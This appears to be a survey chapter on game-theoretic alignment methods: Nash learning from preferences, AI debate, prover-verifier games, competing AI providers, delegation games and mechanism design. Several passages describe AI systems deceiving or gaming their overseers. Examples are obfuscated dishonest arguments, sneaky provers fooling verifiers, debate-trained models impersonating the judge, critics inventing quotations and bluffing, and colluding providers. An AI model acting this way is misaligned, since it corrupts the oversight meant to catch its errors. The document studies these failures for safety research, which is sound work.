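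In the first example, A, B and C all win half the time against the equilibrium mixture, but in the worst quarter of contests C wins 43% of the time, A 40% and B only 23%, because B does badly against A. A risk-sensitive player would therefore give B less often. Horwitz and colleagues prove that, with the usual penalty, these games have a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, so self-play with one model still works.

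They trained language models on a dataset that labels answers for both preference and harm. The table gives percentages for the worst eighth of prompts in each set. A win means the answer was both preferred and safer.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Preference and safety conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Exponential formula, setting 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
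| Exponential formula, setting 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Worst quarter | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| Worst eighth | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

The evidence is too weak to fully support Horwitz and colleagues' description of this as robustness without a loss of average performance. Only one of the four risk-sensitive versions in the table improved on all four sets, and each test used 100 prompts, so the worst eighth contained only 12 or 13 prompts. On random prompts, the margins of error for the best version and the ordinary one were 9.5 and 12.3 points, about as large as the difference between the two versions.

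The paper's motivating cases are chatbots that harm a few vulnerable users, but its main method guards against the rival answers that a policy performs worst against. The win rate against each one is still an average over people. The framework also allows a risk measure over annotators or groups, which would address vulnerable users more directly.

### Errors in the preference model

The quality of the equilibrium policy depends on the preferences that define it, even if annotators answer honestly. If the preference model's probabilities are wrong by at most ε for every pair of answers, the policy wins at least ½ − ε of the time against any other policy. In the first example, suppose the model estimates that A beats C 55% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. A then appears to beat both other answers, so the equilibrium policy always answers A, which actually loses to C 60% of the time.

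Shi and colleagues found that the equilibrium still picks a Condorcet winner if the preference model gets the direction of every majority right, even if its percentages are wrong. To keep the policy within the Smith set, the model's probability that answer A beats answer B and its probability that B beats A must also add up to 1. Several preference models in use do not guarantee this. Developers can enforce it by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

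Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to stay accurate for longer than a reward model as the policy changes. The score a reward model fits to an answer depends on which other answers were in the training comparisons, whereas the probability that people prefer one answer to another does not. New data can therefore extend the old preference model instead of replacing it. But with limited data, a preference model can still be unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. As in Self-RedTeam, further self-play will not reveal the judge's errors.

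## Debate and prover–verifier games

In a debate, the players tell the judge what is wrong with each other's answers, whereas the judges in Self-RedTeam and Nash learning see only prompts and answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

### The debate game

Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, since each debater maximises its probability of winning. Developers train the debaters through self-play, using the judge's verdicts, and can afterwards use the trained system without holding a debate.

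The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They do not prove the claim, and whether it holds depends on the judge and the task.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement disputes the one before it, so the judge has to follow only one line of argument, not a list of everything relevant to the choice.

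### One path through a large tree

The possible lines of a debate form a tree. Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting primes to show how one path can settle the whole tree. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

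| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is not prime, so Bob wins. Bob would have found the error wherever Alice put it. If she had said six, she could have answered every challenge correctly. Each challenge halves the range, so 20 challenges are enough for a million numbers.

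In the general result, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can decide the problems in the complexity class P. If one adviser supplies evidence for it to check, it can decide those in NP. With two debaters who play optimally for a polynomial number of moves, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

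The proof relies on a known fact, that every question *q* in PSPACE can be written as a formula

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots),$$

where *H* is a check that the judge can carry out. It reads: there is a statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, there is a statement *x*₂, and so on, for which the check succeeds. Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob those marked ∀. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning move at every turn, and if it is false, Bob does. With three moves and two options at each, the tree has eight endpoints and the judge examines one. With 100 moves it has 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints, and the judge still examines one.

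The judge can decide without reading the whole path. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a circuit, and Bob points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, which total 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The paper proves that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

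Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistake in the final check.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Bob could trace Alice's error because he could count the primes in each half. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates between people about physics problems, in which the honest debater often could not trace an error this way. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is called the obfuscated-argument problem.

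Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can settle any single step without much more work. Bob may have good reasons to be sure that the conclusion is false. But if he challenges a step at random, he finds the flaw once in 1,000 tries; otherwise the judge sees a sound step and Alice wins. For an even chance of finding the flaw, he would need 500 steps checked. He can honestly say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same of a correct argument with 1,000 steps, so the judge has little basis for telling the flawed argument from the correct one.

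Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but a dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater can't say which half of the claim is false without finding a factor, which is far harder than running the test. They think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but they found no feature that would let a judge do the same with the physics arguments.

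In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 1,000. The debater has then almost certainly assumed something false, which makes the false answer easy to defend, and doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

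Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish a claim only if the argument for it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. Many sound expert judgements may not meet this condition. An expert can be rightly 90% confident because of long experience, without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing out every step

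*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the 1,000-step case, Bob now finds the flaw because he can check every step himself. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest side's effort grows roughly as *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

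Another theorem allows for disagreement among people. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. Alice estimates that three quarters of people would agree that the study is flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who consider it flawed is close enough to her estimate.

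This theorem assumes that the conclusion is fairly insensitive to such estimates. If the probability of each judgement changes by a small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by at most *K* times as much. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves effort only if *K* is well below √*T*. The theorem also describes only how the number of judgements grows, and the number itself can be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement.

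The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that somebody can write down the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the second assumption may fail because a computation that is short in a form an AI system can check may be far too long to produce in a form a person can check.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore returns to splitting claims but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and chooses which subclaim to divide next. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

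Alice earns a reward if Bob's estimates at two successive levels disagree in the direction she named. For example, Bob might give a claim a probability of 0.9, but his estimates for its subclaims imply only 0.5. If Alice said that 0.9 was too high, she earns 0.4, multiplied by a weight that grows with each level.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, he gives each a 10% chance of being false and still rejects the whole claim. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim to divide next, but Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1, so she earns little.

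The theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the number of levels and ρ a measure of how sensitive the argument is. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, honesty earns her at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob. And for every policy of Alice's there is a reply by Bob, using somewhat more computation than she does, that holds her to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's payoff}] \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta ,$$

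where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. She can therefore earn the full amount only by answering nearly every question correctly. Since the proof builds Bob's policy as a reply to Alice's, the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader.

The number ρ limits how much the conclusion can depend on small changes in the subclaims. If the probability that each subclaim is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρε. If two thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. Three levels of such claims give 1,000 steps. Honesty is then guaranteed a payoff of only 1/10,000, and Bob's computation grows with 1/η², where η has to be smaller than that payoff, so reading the 1,000 steps would take less work.

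The protocol guards against hidden flaws by rejecting any argument that a single flaw could overturn. This is safe, but it also rejects correct arguments of that kind, including many mathematical proofs unless someone finds a more robust way to divide them into subclaims. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

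### Provers and verifiers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil and colleagues, 2021) uses a single prover in place of the two debaters. The verifier has limited computing power and tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover has more computing power and tries to convince the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is right. A verifier trained against such a prover should learn to rely only on messages it can check.

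The order of moves matters. If the verifier ignores every message, the prover has no reason to send useful ones, and if the messages are useless, the verifier is right to ignore them, so these policies form a Nash equilibrium. A verifier that commits first can adopt a rule that rewards checkable evidence. Anil and colleagues found that the games with the desired equilibria are Stackelberg games in which the verifier leads.

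Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They used grade-school mathematics problems, for which the right answers are known, and repeated two steps:

1. Train a small verifier to give each written solution a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
2. Train a larger prover in two roles. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions with high scores, and the "sneaky" prover tries to write wrong solutions with high scores.

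A solution that fits the prover's role always receives a higher reward than one that does not. The helpful prover therefore receives more for a correct solution scored 0.2 than for a wrong one scored 0.9, while the sneaky prover always receives more for wrong solutions. The verifier became harder to fool over training. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the benefit depends on the developer knowing which role a model has learned. The definition of a checkable prover also covers only attacks by provers from the same model family, so a stronger model might still fool the verifier.

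Making solutions easier to check can reduce accuracy, which researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a fixed model to solve the problem and trains a second model to translate the solution into a checkable form. This preserved accuracy and seemed to improve legibility, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends doubly-efficient proofs with a single prover to computations that query an outside source of answers, which represents human judgement in debate theory.

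### A systematic mistake by the judge

Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate wrongly believes that 15 is prime. If Alice says there are seven primes, her only false claim is about 15, and the judge accepts it. If she says six, Bob leads the debate to 15 and wins. The judge's systematic mistake makes the false answer, seven, the equilibrium, even though the judge is right about 15 of the 16 numbers. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a debater can steer the debate towards the cases that the judge gets wrong.

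Random mistakes by the judge do less harm than systematic ones. If the judge reaches the wrong verdict a fifth of the time, whatever the debaters say, the honest debater still wins 80% of debates, and honesty remains the best strategy. The doubly-efficient theorem covers this kind of random error, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats such errors as a weakness of debate and offers only a partial remedy.

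Lying to an uncertain judge can be easy, at least when there is no second debater to refute the lie. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for one side without an opponent. When people were unsure, the models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods did relatively worse only with people who were already confident in the truth.

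### Judges with and without debate

"AI safety via debate" (2018) tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters argued for different digits by choosing a few pixels to show the judge, a classifier that saw only those pixels. The debaters could not falsify the pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage with text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Debate helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges, and selecting more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Much of this benefit may come from the debaters quoting the hidden passage.

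*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer, but this is a weak comparison because such a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

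*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison, in which no model had to defend an answer it considered wrong. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

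Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but their explanation of the earlier mixed results is plausible.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, and the researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after reading a debate. The model judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

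| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the people who read debates had started below chance, and more than half of their improvement only brought them up to the 50% expected from random answers. Their final accuracy of 57.6% on questions with two options is also far too low for reliable supervision.

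An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also recruited people with different prior beliefs, in its case about COVID-19, and found a smaller benefit from debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that a model judge's prior beliefs mattered considerably on subjective questions.

Using several judges with different biases might protect against one judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that weighting people's votes by their confidence gave 65.3% accuracy after a debate. Discussion among three copies of the same model was less promising, because a copy that alone held the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone held the wrong view corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone dissenters corrected wrong views more often than they gave up correct ones.

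### Training debaters against a fixed judge

These experiments mostly used debaters that had not learned to exploit their judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of the original proposal. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded with the share of the judge's eight verdicts that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, rewarded with the share of verdicts that rejected the solution.

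| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and known answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less. In the baseline, which had no critic, accuracy fell as training continued, and the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

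The success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with the limit, the critic seldom conceded by the end of training, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver rebut the critic then restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because their critics had not learned to bluff.

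Wells and colleagues saw the critic win in much the same way in a 2026 research update on training with debate games. It learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed with the solver, then attacked the solution in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy still rose, apparently because better solutions were still more likely to be accepted. With the weaker of two judges, accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, though each setup was run only once. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) also found that a critic prevents the loss of accuracy caused by optimising against a judge alone, but tested only ten coding problems.

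Kenton and colleagues also tested the claim that truth has an advantage. They rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The same model quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions when that was its only task, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

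## Several AI providers and several principals

Debaters want to win the judge's verdict, but companies that supply AI systems may care more about what users do next, such as which product they buy. Several companies may also compete for the same user. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether this competition can protect a user when every provider has its own agenda.

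### A market of misaligned providers

A user must choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *y*, which the providers know more about. A doctor might ask which drug suits a patient. Each provider first commits to a policy for answering, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. In the "selection game", a Stackelberg game with several leaders, the user then compares the policies and consults only the provider that offers the highest expected payoff. Every provider's payoff depends on the user's action, even if the user consulted someone else.

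The providers satisfy market alignment if some weighted sum of their payoffs *U*ᵢ nearly matches the user's payoff *u*. There must be non-negative weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *c* such that

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

Suppose there are two drugs, and each manufacturer runs an AI provider that values the patient's health but gains an extra 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. Neither shares the doctor's aims. But the average of their payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.15 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so ε is 0.

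Theorem 6 of the paper states that in every Nash equilibrium of the selection game, the user's expected payoff is at least *V*\* − 2ε, where *V*\* is the payoff a single provider with exactly the user's aims would deliver. Suppose the user got less than this bound. Any provider could win the user over by adopting the perfectly aligned provider's policy, and the result would be the same whichever provider did so. At equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted sum of their payoffs would not rise. Apart from the constant, that sum stays within ε of the user's payoff before and after the switch. The switch can therefore raise the user's payoff by at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

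The paper gives the example of a judge and two advisers with opposite biases, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and only the advisers know which. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 if the judge convicts an innocent one, and 0 if the judge acquits. The defence lawyer gets 2 if the judge acquits an innocent defendant, 1 if the judge acquits a guilty one, and 0 if the judge convicts. In every case, the advisers' payoffs add up to the judge's.

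| What the judge does | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts everyone | 5/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Acquits the innocent and half of the guilty | 5/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Always decides correctly | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

A prosecutor with no rival would reveal nothing, because the judge would then convict everyone. A defence lawyer with no rival would describe half of the guilty defendants as innocent, which leaves the judge just doubtful enough to acquit them. Neither policy is stable when the two compete. If the judge is convicting everyone, the defence lawyer can attract the judge by offering the truth, which raises the defence's payoff from 0 to 2/3. If the judge is following the defence lawyer's misleading advice, the prosecutor gains by offering the truth. Once both offer the truth, neither can change the verdicts by switching policy alone.

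The judge needs this rivalry as well as both reports. If each adviser ignored the other, the judge could combine their reports and still get only 5/3.

### Shared biases and collusion

If a second prosecutor replaces the defence lawyer, both advisers get 5/3 when the judge convicts everyone and only 4/3 when the judge learns the truth, so both reveal nothing and neither gains by changing. Every weighted sum of their payoffs differs from the judge's payoff by at least 0.5 in some case. The theorem then guarantees the judge a payoff of only 1, less than the judge gets with no advice.

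The most serious objection to relying on competition seems to be that all AI companies may profit when users spend more time or money on AI, even if they favour different products. Adding another company with the same interest does not help.

Market alignment can also arise if every developer tries to match the user's payoff but makes random errors. Collina and colleagues prove that the average of enough independent attempts is then close to that payoff. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 providers to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. A well-chosen weighting might need far fewer, but adding providers does not remove an error that they all share.

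A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out collusion, because it excludes only gains that one player can make alone. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer can't both do better than under the truth, because their payoffs add up to the judge's. With side payments, however, both can gain if they value their payoffs differently in money. If each unit of payoff is worth 3 to the prosecutor and 1 to the defence lawyer, moving from the truth to convicting everyone gains the prosecutor 1 in money and costs the defence lawyer about 0.67. The prosecutor can then pay the defence lawyer 0.80 to stay silent, which leaves both better off and reduces the judge's payoff to 5/3.

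### Experiments on market alignment

To test whether a suitable weighted sum exists in practice, Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent providers. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. On film ratings, with real viewers' average ratings as the user's payoff, the reduction was about 75%, although an unweighted average of the providers did worse than the best single provider. Combinations of nine language models' answers to opinion polls also matched individual people better than any single model did.

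These results support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than its members. They are weaker evidence for the theorem's condition, because they measure average error, whereas the condition limits the largest error. The first two tests also used one model with different prompts as the "providers", rather than products of companies with different interests.

The researchers then computed equilibria for small selection games with up to six providers. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound and was usually above it. In most cases, adding a second provider increased the payoff significantly. The games consisted of payoff tables, so the results do not establish how real companies would behave. The theory also assumes that the user evaluates every policy correctly and that providers reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games.

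### One policy for many users

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection game to users with different aims. The result depends on whether a provider can treat users differently. If it can, and a version of market alignment holds for each user, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider. That comparison covers only information that all the relevant providers have, so users may still miss information that only one provider has.

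If each provider must offer everyone the same policy, as with a model that anyone can download, all users can end up badly off. Suppose two users must each guess a number from 1 to 20 that both providers know. A correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess nothing, and abstaining 0.1. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 abstains, and provider 2 has the opposite interests. If both providers stay silent, both users abstain and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that revealed the number would inform both users and get only 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium. (Both providers revealing the number is another, since neither can then keep it secret alone.)

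With personalised policies, provider 1 informs user 1 and provider 2 informs user 2. Both users get 1, and each provider ends up with 1/3, as in a prisoners' dilemma. The users benefit from personalisation here because the providers compete, whereas a single provider could use it to exploit each user separately.

A stricter condition restores the guarantee without personalisation. Some of the providers' payoffs must be weighted sums of the users' payoffs, and one policy, such as revealing everything, must be best for every user. In a test with opinion polls, Collina and colleagues found errors about 40% larger for the stricter payoff condition than for the weaker one.

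### People who act through agents

AI agents can also act for people and deal with each other directly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each person, called a principal, leaves all decisions to one agent. The agents play according to their own payoffs, but success is measured by how well the principals fare.

In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road, and sharing a road causes congestion.

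| Car 1's road | Car 2's road | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers average 2.5. They would average 5 if car 1 took the beachfront road and car 2 stayed on the motorway. Cooperation between the cars would not reliably achieve this, because cars maximising their combined payoff would take different roads, but the passengers would average only 3 if car 2 were the one on the beachfront. Giving car 1 its passenger's preferences solves the problem, because car 1 then chooses the beachfront while car 2 stays on the motorway.

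Sourbut and colleagues separate four possible sources of failure and measure each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | How closely its preferences match its principal's | How close it comes to its best reply to the others |
| The group | How closely the agents' preferences match each other's | How much the agents gain by cooperating, compared with their worst equilibrium |

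The paper compares an agent's preferences with its principal's by shifting and rescaling both payoff functions to a common size, then measuring the distance between them. Using the distance measure from the paper's experiments, car 1 has an individual alignment of 0.24 and car 2 has one of 0.90. Both cars have an individual capability of 1 because each makes its best reply, but their collective capability is 0 because they remain at the game's only equilibrium.

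The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff *ŵ* can fall below the best achievable, *ŵ*\*:

$$\hat w^{*} - \hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}_i) \;+\; r\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon) + (1-\mathrm{CC})(w^{*}-w_0)\big] \;+\; R.$$

The first term adds up the agents' misalignment. IAᵢ is agent *i*'s individual alignment, m̂ᵢ is the size of its principal's payoffs, *n* is the number of pairs and *K* is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The bracket covers the agents' own losses. *w*\* is their best average payoff, *w*₀ is the average in their worst equilibrium, *w*_ε is the lowest average their individual mistakes allow, and CC is their collective capability. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale, and *R* corrects for differences in scale between pairs. Alignment within the group appears in a separate bound on how far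 the best average falls short of everyone getting their favourite outcome.

A low score on one measure can lead to a bad outcome even when scores on the others are high. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which every agent is perfectly aligned and capable, yet the only equilibrium leaves the principals near the bottom of the range of possible payoffs. In other games, perfectly rational agents reach the ideal outcome, but small mistakes can lead to nearly the worst one.

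The paper describes solving all four problems as "both necessary *and* sufficient" in general, but its Proposition 3 qualifies this. Suppose two assistants with perfect scores arrange a meeting. Monday is worth 3 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and Tuesday is worth 4 to Ben and nothing to Ann. Ben's assistant has the right preferences but records Tuesday as worth 2. The assistants choose Monday because it maximises the total of their own payoffs, although Tuesday would give Ann and Ben a higher total. Unless all the agents' payoffs have the same scale relative to their principals', the theorem guarantees only that no other choice would help one principal without hurting the other. Someone must therefore decide how to compare one person's gains with another's.

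In simulations with randomly generated games, the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate easily in games with only about ten outcomes. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from observed play, since estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved.

### People who misreport their preferences

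When many people share one model, they may each try to steer it toward their own preferences. Nash learning combines people's preferences by win rate, but takes the reported preferences as given. Cai and colleagues therefore treat combining conflicting preferences as partly a problem of mechanism design, in which the designer chooses a game's rules so that self-interested players produce a desired result.

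Suppose two departments of a company share a model, and the developer picks the answer style with the highest total score. Department B reports its scores honestly, but Department A understates how much it likes the balanced style.

| Style | A's true score | B's score | True total | A's false score | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
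| Formal | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The false report changes the model's style from balanced to playful. A's true payoff rises from 0.6 to 1, B's drops from 0.9 to 0.2, and the true total drops from 1.5 to 1.2.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study this problem as the "RLHF Game". Each group reports a reward model and its number of members, and the developer maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove that if the developer charges the groups nothing, a group that gives every answer a positive score but likes some more than others can always gain from some false report, whatever the others report. For example, it can lower the score of the answer it likes least. The proof assumes that every answer keeps some probability after training.

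Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. Group *i* pays

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i),$$

where *W*₋ᵢ is the other groups' total reward minus the training penalty. Without A, the developer would choose the formal style, worth 1 to B. If A reports honestly, B gets 0.9, so A pays 0.1 and keeps 0.5. If A lies, B gets 0.2, so A pays 0.8 and keeps 0.2.

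Honesty is optimal in general because, after the charge, a group's payoff is its own true reward plus *W*₋ᵢ, minus an amount its report cannot affect. The group therefore wants the developer to maximise the sum of its true reward and *W*₋ᵢ, which the developer does when the group reports truthfully. If the developer's copy of each reward model has errors of up to ε, a group with *w* members can gain at most 2*w*ε by lying about its preferences.

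With *n* groups, computing the mechanism's charges takes *n* extra training runs, each leaving out one group. Sun and colleagues suggest reusing models saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the incentive to report honestly in theory, but the developer may then have to pay some groups. Honest groups may also have to pay, and developers have little freedom to change this because, with the usual KL penalty, any other charges that ensure honesty differ only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. The method also requires an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it does not cover training that maximises the reward of the worst-off group. The guarantee does not cover groups that coordinate their lies either.

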